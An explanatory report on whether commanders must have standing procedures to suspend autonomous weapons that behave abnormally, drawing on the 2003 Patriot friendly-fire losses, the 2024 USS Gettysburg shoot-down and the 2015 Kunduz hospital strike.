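# Suspending autonomous weapons when they behave abnormally, and whether commanders must have a procedure for it

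## What it means to suspend an autonomous weapon, and who could have to do it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. To suspend one is to stop its use, or the use of one of its functions, until stated conditions are met. A standing suspension procedure is a written rule that sets out in advance which anomalies stop use, who stops it, how widely the suspension applies, and what must happen before use resumes. It is unsettled whether the law obliges a commander to have such a procedure, and what the legal position is of a commander who never made one and whose weapon then kills people it should not have. No court has ruled on either question.

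### Which weapons count

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2013 and went more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. On 4 September 2026, a UN group of government experts adopted a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in paragraph 25 of its report. According to Aurel Sari's post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), such a system is a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, and must do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries supported the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is not a treaty, and a conference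 in November fell short of a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The condition about deadly results excludes fewer weapons than it seems to. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out that a weapon built only to hit objects can still kill people when debris falls on a town, and they call the UN definition far too broad. They also note that the definition most governments and campaigners use already covers weapons several decades old, including missile-interception systems.

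The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is autonomous or not depending on its setting, at least in ordinary usage. In automatic mode, the software picks out incoming missiles and engages them while a crew watches and can override it. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member decides on each engagement. The UN wording is based on what a system is capable of, so read literally, it covers a Patriot battery even while the crew makes every decision.

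Batteries of this sort are comparatively easy to supervise. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives two reasons. First, the user is in the same place as the weapon, and so notices when the surroundings change and can switch it off. Second, the targets are simple projectiles in the sky, so the user has a fair idea of what might make the weapon fire. Newer weapons use artificial intelligence to recognise more complicated targets, move around more, and sometimes operate in swarms. An operator far from such a weapon has less information for judging whether it is behaving normally.

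### Anomalies, malfunctions, errors and unlawful attacks

An anomaly is behaviour or output that differs from what people expected based on testing, the mission settings or the operator's understanding. It need not have hurt anyone. "Malfunction" is a narrower term, meaning that a part or piece of code does not work as designed.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, defines "failure" broadly enough to come close to the idea of an anomaly. The definition covers any "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, and any inability to perform as intended. The listed causes include malfunction, human error, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unanticipated battlefield situations. The words "or perceived" matter for a suspension rule because an operator in combat can act only on what they perceive, and cannot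 wait for an engineer to find the cause.

Better testing would not remove the problem. UNIDIR (2021), the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in the field as in tests, because clean data is hard to collect in war. Some failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* argues that teams of humans and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

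A hypothetical case shows how the categories differ. A unit flies armed drones whose image-recognition software looks for tanks. In testing, the software mislabelled 2 of every 100 trucks as tanks, and the commander accepted that rate.

On Monday a camera jams on one drone, which flies home. Testers had seen this fault and the manual describes it, so the malfunction is not an anomaly. Over the next three days the drones pass 300 enemy supply trucks, misidentify six as tanks and destroy those six. The operator did not mean to hit trucks, so these are unintended engagements. But six in 300 matches the error rate found in testing, nothing has broken, and enemy supply trucks are lawful targets.

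Then it snows, and the software labels 30 of the next 100 trucks as tanks while the weapons are still locked. This output is far outside anything the tests predicted, so it is an anomaly, even though every component works as built and no drone has fired. The next day the weather clears and the software performs normally again. The commander sends a drone to attack a tank, knowing that its crew has surrendered and is still inside. The drone finds and destroys the tank as expected, but the attack is unlawful.

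The drones could have kept flying through the snow if the rule had been to stop them only for malfunctions, while a rule that stopped them for any error would have grounded them even when their error rate was one the commander had already accepted. The Department of Defense also accepts some error. It says it aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

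Counting errors can sometimes distinguish an anomaly from ordinary error. At the tested rate, 100 trucks should produce about two false labels. If the errors are independent, six or more would occur by chance in only about 1.5% of groups of 100, so six is a reason to suspect that something has changed, and thirty leaves no real doubt. A single false label is not enough to tell, and an operator who sees only one drone's output may never see enough of them.

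### Four levels of suspension

Suspension can range from stopping one shot to stopping every copy of a program. Separating four levels is useful because different people normally have the authority to order a stop at each. American rules illustrate who they are.

The narrowest kind of suspension is to abort one engagement. The operator has to do this, because nobody else is close enough to act in time. The US Department of Defense uses the term "operator-supervised" for autonomous weapons that let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Not every autonomous weapon allows this, so the department also requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off by itself or get further input from the operator before continuing. This rule would not stop the drones in the snow, which were within their time and area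 but misidentified what they were looking at.

At the second level, a person takes over one function and the rest of the weapon keeps working. A Patriot crew can switch from automatic to semi-automatic engagement. It can also take over identification, which means sorting friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The operator makes the change, and the department requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The unit commander more often chooses the mode, within limits set by higher command. In US air defence, the area air defence commander, who runs the air-defence battle across a theatre of war, sets those limits. *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a US Air Force advisory paper on doctrine, describes how that officer can delegate authority to regional and sector commanders. Some of that authority can pass down to the tactical level, including control over fire control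 orders and the weapons control status (how freely crews may fire). A person approving each shot may be too slow when many missiles arrive at once, which is the kind of attack armies built automatic modes for.

Standing down all of one unit's systems is a decision for the unit's commander or a superior. In air defence this authority is again split, because an army officer commands the battery while the area air defence commander normally controls its fire. The US Air Force paper explains that the area air defence commander also assigns the battery to protect particular places on a list of defended assets. A battery commander who takes the launchers out of action because of a suspect identification leaves one of those places exposed. The officer responsible for the list has to know at once, and may have reasons to refuse the stand-down.

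The fourth level is to withdraw a model or a software version everywhere it is in use. No field commander can do this alone. Under the US directive, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before fielding, and again if a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, targets or environment. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles go through ordinary procurement instead. The military department that owns a weapon must work with the Pentagon's research and testing offices to provide for monitoring that detects when changes call for new tests. The directive also commits the Pentagon to keeping the ability to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that show unintended behaviour. It does not name an official who must withdraw a fielded version, but the task would most likely fall to the department that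 owns the weapon.

These levels depend on one another. If the fault is in the software, every unit running that version has it, and a crew that aborts one engagement protects only the people in front of its own weapon. The crew can see the anomaly but cannot withdraw the version, and the officials who can withdraw it are far away. Someone has to relay the crew's report to those officials, and it is much easier to decide who will do this before any shots are fired.

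Networks further complicate suspension. Sari, in the EJIL: Talk! post, describes systems in which one sensor finds a possible target, another component validates it, and a third carries out the attack, with the roles changing as circumstances change. He reads the UN words "operating together" as loose enough to cover these shifting combinations, so it isn't always possible to determine in advance what the weapon system consists of. Suspending one launcher would not stop a faulty analysis program from passing the same bad target to another launcher.

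### Three questions about duty and crime

Arguments about commanders and autonomous weapons tend to run three questions together:

1. Does anyone have a duty to stop once an anomaly has appeared?
2. Does the commander have a duty to prepare a procedure beforehand?
3. Is a breach of either duty a crime?

If the operator in the snow example sees the 30 false labels but unlocks the weapons anyway, and a drone destroys a truck full of farm workers, the question is then whether he had to stop. The nearest existing rule is the treaty duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

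Now suppose that the operator wanted to stop the drones. Nobody had told him how many false labels were too many or who could ground the drones, and one of them hit the truck while he was still looking for someone to ask. His conduct is hard to fault, so the question is whether the commander should have prepared for this beforehand. One can argue that a duty to stop does little good unless someone has made stopping possible, so it implies a duty to prepare. A commander could answer that the law requires her to spare civilians but lets her choose how, and that a trained operator with a radio was enough.

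Even if the law imposes both duties, breaking them is not necessarily a crime. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that only some of a state's breaches of international law are breaches of the law of war, and only the serious ones among those are war crimes. It also notes that international law does not criminalise breaches of the duty to take precautions in attack. A duty to prepare a suspension procedure would most naturally fall under that duty. A person who uses an autonomous weapon intending to hit civilians, or knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive, can be guilty of a war crime. Whether recklessness is enough is disputed. Nobody in the snow wanted to kill farm workers, so a prosecution of the operator who unlocked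 the weapons would probably depend on how that dispute is resolved.

### Who answers for the harm

Four kinds of responsibility are possible, and more than one can apply to the same event. State responsibility arises when conduct attributable to a country, such as an act or omission of its armed forces, breaches one of its international obligations. It carries no criminal punishment. Direct responsibility is an individual's criminal liability for their own act, order or omission. Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control. It requires that a subordinate committed a crime, so it is hard to apply when only the machine failed. Military discipline depends on each country's own service law, and a neglectful officer can be reprimanded, removed or court-martialled even if no international crime took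 place.

State responsibility depends the least of the four on any one person's state of mind, so it may be the easiest to establish after an accident. It is also the least useful for deciding what a particular commander should have done. Bo and colleagues find that the number of people involved in an autonomous weapon, from designers and buyers to operators, makes it hard to say under what conditions a commander would be responsible for a war crime committed with it. The different levels of suspension add to this difficulty. If a commander did not ground her own unit's drones, a court could reasonably ask why. But she cannot withdraw the software from every other unit, so if the same error kills people in another sector a week later, all she could have done about it was report the error.

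## Air-defence systems that fired on their own side: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from its own carrier group and nearly hit a second. Military investigators studied all three losses, and their published findings show much of what the crews saw and which faults were already known.

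Friendly fire is not in itself a war crime. The war crimes that concern attacks include attacks on civilians and on enemies who can no longer fight, among others, but not a mistaken shot at an allied warplane. These cases are therefore more relevant to weapon design and officers' discipline than to criminal liability. They also did not involve modern AI. A Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system, but on the Gettysburg the captain decided to fire. His case is an analogy for what can happen when the person deciding whether to fire relies on automated identification that has stopped working.

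### How a Patriot crew tells friend from enemy

A Patriot battery has launchers, a radar and a control station with a crew. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), its computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and path, and use these to distinguish friendly planes from hostile ones and one type of missile from another. The crew sees the result as an icon on a screen. The system also sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. If the transponder is broken, the system gets no reply, just as it gets none from a missile.

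Two soldiers handle a Patriot engagement, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT course slides. An officer checks the identification and decides whether to fire, and an assistant helps with the tracks and launches the missile. Bertuccelli allows 10 to 60 seconds for the identification.

### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired a missile in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

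The findings of the RAF board of inquiry appear in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal gives slightly less, and adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had hit a real Iraqi missile the day before. It is less certain whether the system was in automatic mode. Bertuccelli's slides note a belief that the shoot-downs happened in that mode, but the board describes a crew that weighed the decision and launched the missile. The board's account deserves more weight because the board had witness statements and the wreckage.

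The board found several contributory factors, the first of which was the software's criteria for recognising a hostile missile. The computer used flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado coming down to land met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. An RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could meet the criteria. If so, any friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could have produced the same symbol by flying towards a battery on a path that fitted the criteria.

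The crew's training made them likely to act on the symbol. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but it covered generic threats, with little on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. The board believed the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft.

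The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board wrote that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. An analysis in *The Cove*, the Australian Army's professional-development site, points out that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's IFF worked. A crew that knew two friendly aircraft were returning together would have been more likely to override the classification.

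Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, which the missing link may also explain, so it could check the Tornado only by Mode 4. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Air commanders had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not follow it because they did not know about the fault.

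According to *The Cove*, the battery was under "weapons tight", which allows crews to fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. The software made that identification, so the order gave little protection against a software error. The British board concluded that the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to keep a crew from misidentifying a friendly aircraft and shooting it down.

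*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, which is compatible with the British findings. Nobody faced charges or discipline. If a crew can follow every rule and still shoot down an ally, the rules themselves need explaining, but the published findings do not assign personal responsibility for them.

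### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Within two or three days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. FlightGlobal dates the incident to 25 March, while the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, published the following month, gives 24 March. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the Patriot's radar but hurt nobody. The Air Force maintained that he had not known the radar was American.

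Much less is public about what the soldiers in that battery saw. The accounts come mostly from the pilots' side and don't say what symbol was on the screen, what mode the system was in, or how much time the crew had. By then commanders knew that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado, though investigators had not yet explained why. Pilots were also reporting that Patriots had locked onto them. An article on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quotes an F-16 pilot: "Those guys were locking us up on a regular basis." Other pilots called radar-control planes to have a Patriot break its lock. A radar lock is not a shot, and some locks may have been routine, but these pilots were reporting possible anomalies that the battery's own crew could not see.

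On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when two Patriot batteries near Karbala mistook his plane for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reconstructs the sequence from Central Command's summary. One battery identified the plane as an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also classed the plane as a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The command centre ordered a launch, which killed White.

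Investigators found that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". In effect, the staff treated the second report as independent confirmation. But two batteries using similar software to interpret the same aircraft can make the same mistake, in which case the second report is much weaker evidence than it seems. The summary did not explain why the software or the operators mistook a plane for a missile, or give the decision time in minutes. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

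### What commanders ordered between the incidents

Eleven days passed between the first loss and the last. No published finding, including the British summary, mentions an order restricting Patriot fire in that time, and neither do the press accounts of Central Command's two investigations.

After White's death, according to Trench Art, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF code, which was more reliable. Trench Art does not quote these instructions or describe how they reached the batteries, so it is unclear whether the orders set a condition for returning to automatic mode.

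The Washington Post writes that the command centre ordered two missiles launched, but in the passage NBC News quotes, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". If the centre had to give that order, the launchers were probably not ready to fire beforehand. Somebody may have been holding them back as a precaution because of the Tornado, or they may have been at normal readiness between attacks. Even if it was a precaution, it could not have saved White, because it applied only until a missile threat appeared, and his plane looked like one.

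A ban on automatic mode might not have saved him either. Staff at two batteries and a command centre all believed the incorrect classification, so a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would have left the decision to people who were already mistaken. They needed a reason to doubt the symbol, or information from another source.

Critics thought the Army should have gone further after the first incident. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of the Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, told the Los Angeles Times that the system "should have been stood down" until the Army knew why it was hitting friendly aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, argued for much more restrictive rules of engagement, since no Iraqi aircraft were flying and almost any plane had to be American or British. His proposal would have kept the batteries available against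 missiles, but it would have done little to protect White or the Tornado's crew unless it also covered targets that the system displayed as missiles, because nobody in those batteries thought they were shooting at an aircraft.

The Army had a serious reason to keep using the Patriot, since a complete stand-down would have left troops exposed to Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later credited the system with shooting down eight of these missiles and possibly a ninth.

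### Why crews trusted the classification

In January 2005 the same panel reviewed the Patriot's performance and criticised how the Army had used it. MIT Technology Review quotes the panel's finding that the batteries followed a "largely automatic" protocol and that operators had learned in training "to trust the system's software". The panel thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. The United States and its allies had deployed 62 batteries, but Iraq mounted no such attacks.

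The size of the attack matters, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 20,000 friendly flights pass within range of the batteries during a war, and the software mistakes one in 5,000 of them for a missile. Crews will see four false missiles. If the enemy fires nine real ones, almost a third of the missile symbols on the screens are friendly aircraft. If the enemy fires 900, fewer than one in 200 are. The software is equally accurate in both wars, but in the first, crews that trust it will shoot down far more friendly aircraft for each missile they stop.

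The possible consequences of holding fire also push crews towards shooting. Bertuccelli estimates that a missile that gets through could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a mistaken shot kills *F* people and a missile that gets through kills *M*, a crew that wants to minimise expected deaths should fire whenever the probability that the target is hostile exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). With *F* at 10 and *M* at 1,000, that threshold is about 1%, so a crew following this rule would have to fire even if it were 98% sure that the target was friendly.

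The calculation is very different for an anti-radiation missile, which the Tornado appeared to be, because such a missile aims at the radar. When the F-16 pilot fired one at a Patriot battery, it destroyed the radar but injured no soldiers. If the expected toll were two deaths, equal to the Tornado's crew, the threshold would rise to 50%. In practice it would be somewhat lower, because troops lose their protection when the radar is destroyed. "Engage early" is still much easier to defend for a ballistic missile heading towards a crowded base than for a missile heading towards a radar.

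Crews in 2003 were poorly prepared to make distinctions of this kind. The analysis in *The Cove* cites the US Army's finding that training had concentrated on rote drills. It also cites Army laboratory research on how often soldiers changed posts, which kept crews from gaining the years of experience the system required. One lesson the Army drew was that extensive automation with inadequately trained operators can produce "a de-facto fully automated system". Requiring a crew member's approval adds no protection if the crew neither has the information needed to refuse nor is in the habit of refusing.

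Bertuccelli asks in his slides why crews kept using automatic mode if they knew the radar had problems. They did not seem to raise their threshold for firing or lose trust in the system. He suspected that time pressure and the fear of missing a missile mattered more than standard models of such decisions allow for. This is conjecture, since his was a short course study and he did not interview the crews involved. If he is right, telling crews to be more sceptical would not have been enough, and someone outside the control station would have had to change what the crews were allowed to do.

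The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had "performed very poorly" and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Operators would still have needed working communications to use greater control well.

### USS Gettysburg

In late 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, from the Red Sea. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them. The US Navy released its investigation a year later, with many passages redacted.

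The ship had trouble with identification long before that night. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation, reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that let the cruiser work with other units. This affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on two more faults. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. The IFF equipment intermittently displayed out-of-date returns, failed to show some encrypted replies, and failed to match replies to the tracks the ships shared.

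*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. The sailors on watch during the shooting did not know that IFF was not working. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

This ignorance was dangerous because the ship relied on IFF as its last check before firing. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the incident, explains that the missile system sends an IFF challenge before every shot and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid encrypted reply. If the equipment fails to receive or process a reply, the system lets the crew fire, as it would at an enemy missile.

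Several other things went wrong that evening. Link 16 was down for about three hours. Commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the cruiser had not taken part in planning the night's strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. As the jets came back, the crew was changing watch, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning plane had malfunctioned. The ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the jets still in the air appeared on their screens as "unknown".

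The first missile brought down an F/A-18, whose crew ejected and survived. The crew of a second jet, approaching the carrier about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated and prepared to eject, but waited a moment, and the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

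While this was happening, a legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain then went almost five minutes without ordering anyone to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. According to The War Zone, calls to cease fire did go out, but people ignored them or did not hear them. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after five minutes could not have protected the second crew. Someone would have had to stop all firing on the first report of a friendly aircraft, before checking whether it was true.

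Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes investigators' finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The watchstanders had failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and intervening when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

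Investigators criticised Hodges most directly. They concluded that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. These findings are compatible because, although Hodges had a ship full of degraded equipment and little time with the strike group, he could have learned how bad the equipment was and allowed for it.

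Hodges left command about a month later. The Navy has not announced what discipline, if any, he or anyone else received. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* described measures ranging from the loss of a watch qualification to administrative procedures under military law. In 2003, by contrast, American investigators cleared the crews. The Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision against what he could have known, whereas Central Command had accepted compliance with existing rules as sufficient in the Tornado case.

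Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, also criticised himself, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, considering the state of its equipment and its proficiency. Nobody had considered the faults together and asked whether the ship should still be firing under the same rules. The IFF software problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ship's combat system, and started 15 training initiatives.

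### Kuwait in 2026

On the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Early reports conflicted over the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) describes a general view that it was a Patriot but also cites anonymous sources who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. It is therefore unclear whether automation played any part, or whether the people responsible had a chance to stop after the first aircraft.

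### Whether a trigger required anyone to stop

A valid IFF reply was the trigger for stopping a single shot from both the Patriot and the Gettysburg's missile system. The British board concluded that a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. But this safeguard depends on equipment in both the aircraft and the firing unit, and if either fails, the crew gets no warning that the safeguard has stopped working.

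A failed IFF could itself have been a trigger for tighter limits on firing. Nobody could see the fault in the Tornado's IFF, so only a test in flight could have revealed it. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry therefore recommended an IFF check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off. Somebody could, however, have noticed that the battery had no data link to headquarters and no Mode 1 codes. No rule in the published findings required the battery to stop firing at apparent anti-radiation missiles until someone fixed these problems. The analysis in *The Cove* recommends adjusting the rules of engagement when a battery is isolated, which would come close to such a rule.

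People on the Gettysburg had known about the faults for weeks. The published findings mention no rule that restricted firing because of them, though one may have existed, since parts of the findings are redacted. Such a rule would have been difficult to design. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), a compilation of other reporting, cites 11 identification failures a day. If that figure is right, stopping all fire at every failure would have repeatedly left the carrier without its main air-defence ship during missile attacks. A more practical rule might have required the watch, whenever IFF was unreliable, to confirm the positions of friendly aircraft by radio before firing at an unknown track.

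A confirmed hit on a friendly aircraft was the clearest possible trigger for a suspension. Commanders had eleven days to act after the Tornado was hit, but the published findings mention no restriction from that period. The Gettysburg's crew had about a minute. Navy personnel could call for a stop with "bittersweet", the code word for suspected friendly fire, or with standard orders to hold or cease fire. However, nothing published indicates that a report of a friendly aircraft under fire made stopping compulsory. The battle watch captain had to judge whether the report was true while the ship was shooting.

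Cirincione proposed standing the Patriots down until the Army understood the cause. That would have given commanders a firm trigger for suspension, but nobody could have met the condition for resuming during the war. The British and American findings on the Tornado came out 14 months after its loss. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on White's death, and its summary still did not explain the misidentification. Commanders could have returned a battery to normal rules once it had its codes loaded and a working link to headquarters, which they could have checked much sooner.

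## The Kunduz hospital strike of 2015: warning signs, a late stop and the legal outcome

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for half an hour on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), killing at least 30 people. A crew flew the aircraft and fired its guns, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but the strike is the closest well-documented case to the problem of suspension because a targeting system gave an odd result, crew members noticed, and the attack went ahead anyway. Because the victims were patients and medical staff, the strike led to a dispute about war crimes, unlike the friendly-fire cases.

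The fullest account is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which draws on the gunship's video and audio recordings. Officials blacked out many names and exact times before publishing the report. MSF (2015) based its own review on interviews with staff, phone records and photographs.

### The missing no-strike list

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September. American special forces and Afghan troops fought to retake the city, and by the night of 2 October they had held a police compound there for almost two days. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan authorities again on 29 September. The hospital had been on the American no-strike list, a database of sites that forces may not attack, for nearly a year. At least 35 people in the American and allied commands had received its location by email, but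 the gunship's crew had not.

The gunship took off 69 minutes early because the troops in the city needed support. Its crew had no mission briefing and no charts showing protected sites. A headquarters officer emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft at 6:47 p.m., but the data link failed and the message never arrived. Nobody at headquarters checked that the crew had received it or tried to send the location by radio, although the radio worked and the crew sent five voice reports during the mission. Without the data link, headquarters also lost its main way of following the aircraft in real time.

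A standing suspension procedure could have required the crew to hold fire over the city once the link was lost, until someone read out the nearby no-strike sites by radio. The crew had time for this, since they watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing. Headquarters could also have sent the drone it had over Kunduz to look at the target. That drone was watching a prison in the south of the city because staff were mistaken about where the Afghan troops were going.

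Investigators found that no headquarters used a contingency procedure when its systems failed. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, later approved a recommendation that subordinate commands write one covering primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. US doctrine required no minimum set of mission documents before an AC-130 took off, so the aircraft left despite the missing charts.

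### Coordinates in an open field

Afghan special forces planned to clear an Afghan intelligence service compound that night, believing the Taliban held it. The American ground commander passed its coordinates to the gunship through an air controller, a member of the ground force who directs aircraft by radio. When the crew entered the coordinates, the sensor pointed at an open field 329 metres from the compound. This was probably because the aircraft had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate.

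The sensor operator searched the area for a better match and found a large compound, the hospital, about 300 metres from the field. The navigator asked the air controller whether this was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller said it was. Nobody in the ground force could see the compound, but the controller did not tell the crew this.

The crew sensibly asked about the anomaly, but the people they asked had no independent way of checking it, much as the second Patriot battery's report in 2003 added little to the first. The navigator described the new compound without giving its coordinates, which only the crew knew until one minute before the attack. A useful procedure would have required the crew to read out the coordinates of the building they were watching, and headquarters to compare them with both the original target and the no-strike list.

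The gunship later moved directly over the city, and the operator entered the original coordinates again. This time the sensor pointed at the intelligence compound, the correct target. He told the crew that he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before declaring people hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the air controller that the coordinates led to an open field and asked for a description of the target. The coordinates had led to a field only when the gunship was in its distant orbit.

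The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, while the intelligence compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. The crew concluded that the hospital was the target. One crew member later wrote that they "knew with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the right compound.

A rule that only told the crew to seek clarification would not have prevented the attack, because they sought it and got a wrong answer. The description they received did not explain why the more accurate sensor reading pointed to a different building. An effective procedure would have had to forbid firing until someone explained that discrepancy, and let the sensor operator impose the hold without first persuading the navigator.

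An autonomous weapon could make the same mistake if its software searched near a set of coordinates for whatever best matched a description. No sensor operator would be there to object, so the weapon itself would have to hold fire when the image did not match the coordinates.

### Whether the crew had time to wait

The ground commander said he authorised the strike because he believed enemy fire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near its target. In fact the convoy was about nine kilometres away and not under fire, and the gunship had been tracking it. The crew had seen nine people in the hospital compound, none visibly armed or doing anything hostile. Investigators concluded that the target was not time-sensitive. The aircraft had recently refuelled, and the crew could have checked with several headquarters.

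In other circumstances a delay could lead to soldiers' deaths, so a suspension procedure would probably need an exception for troops under attack. But the ground commander invoked self-defence that night, and an exception that depended only on his word would have let the strike go ahead. The exception would have to depend on something others could verify, such as the convoy's position.

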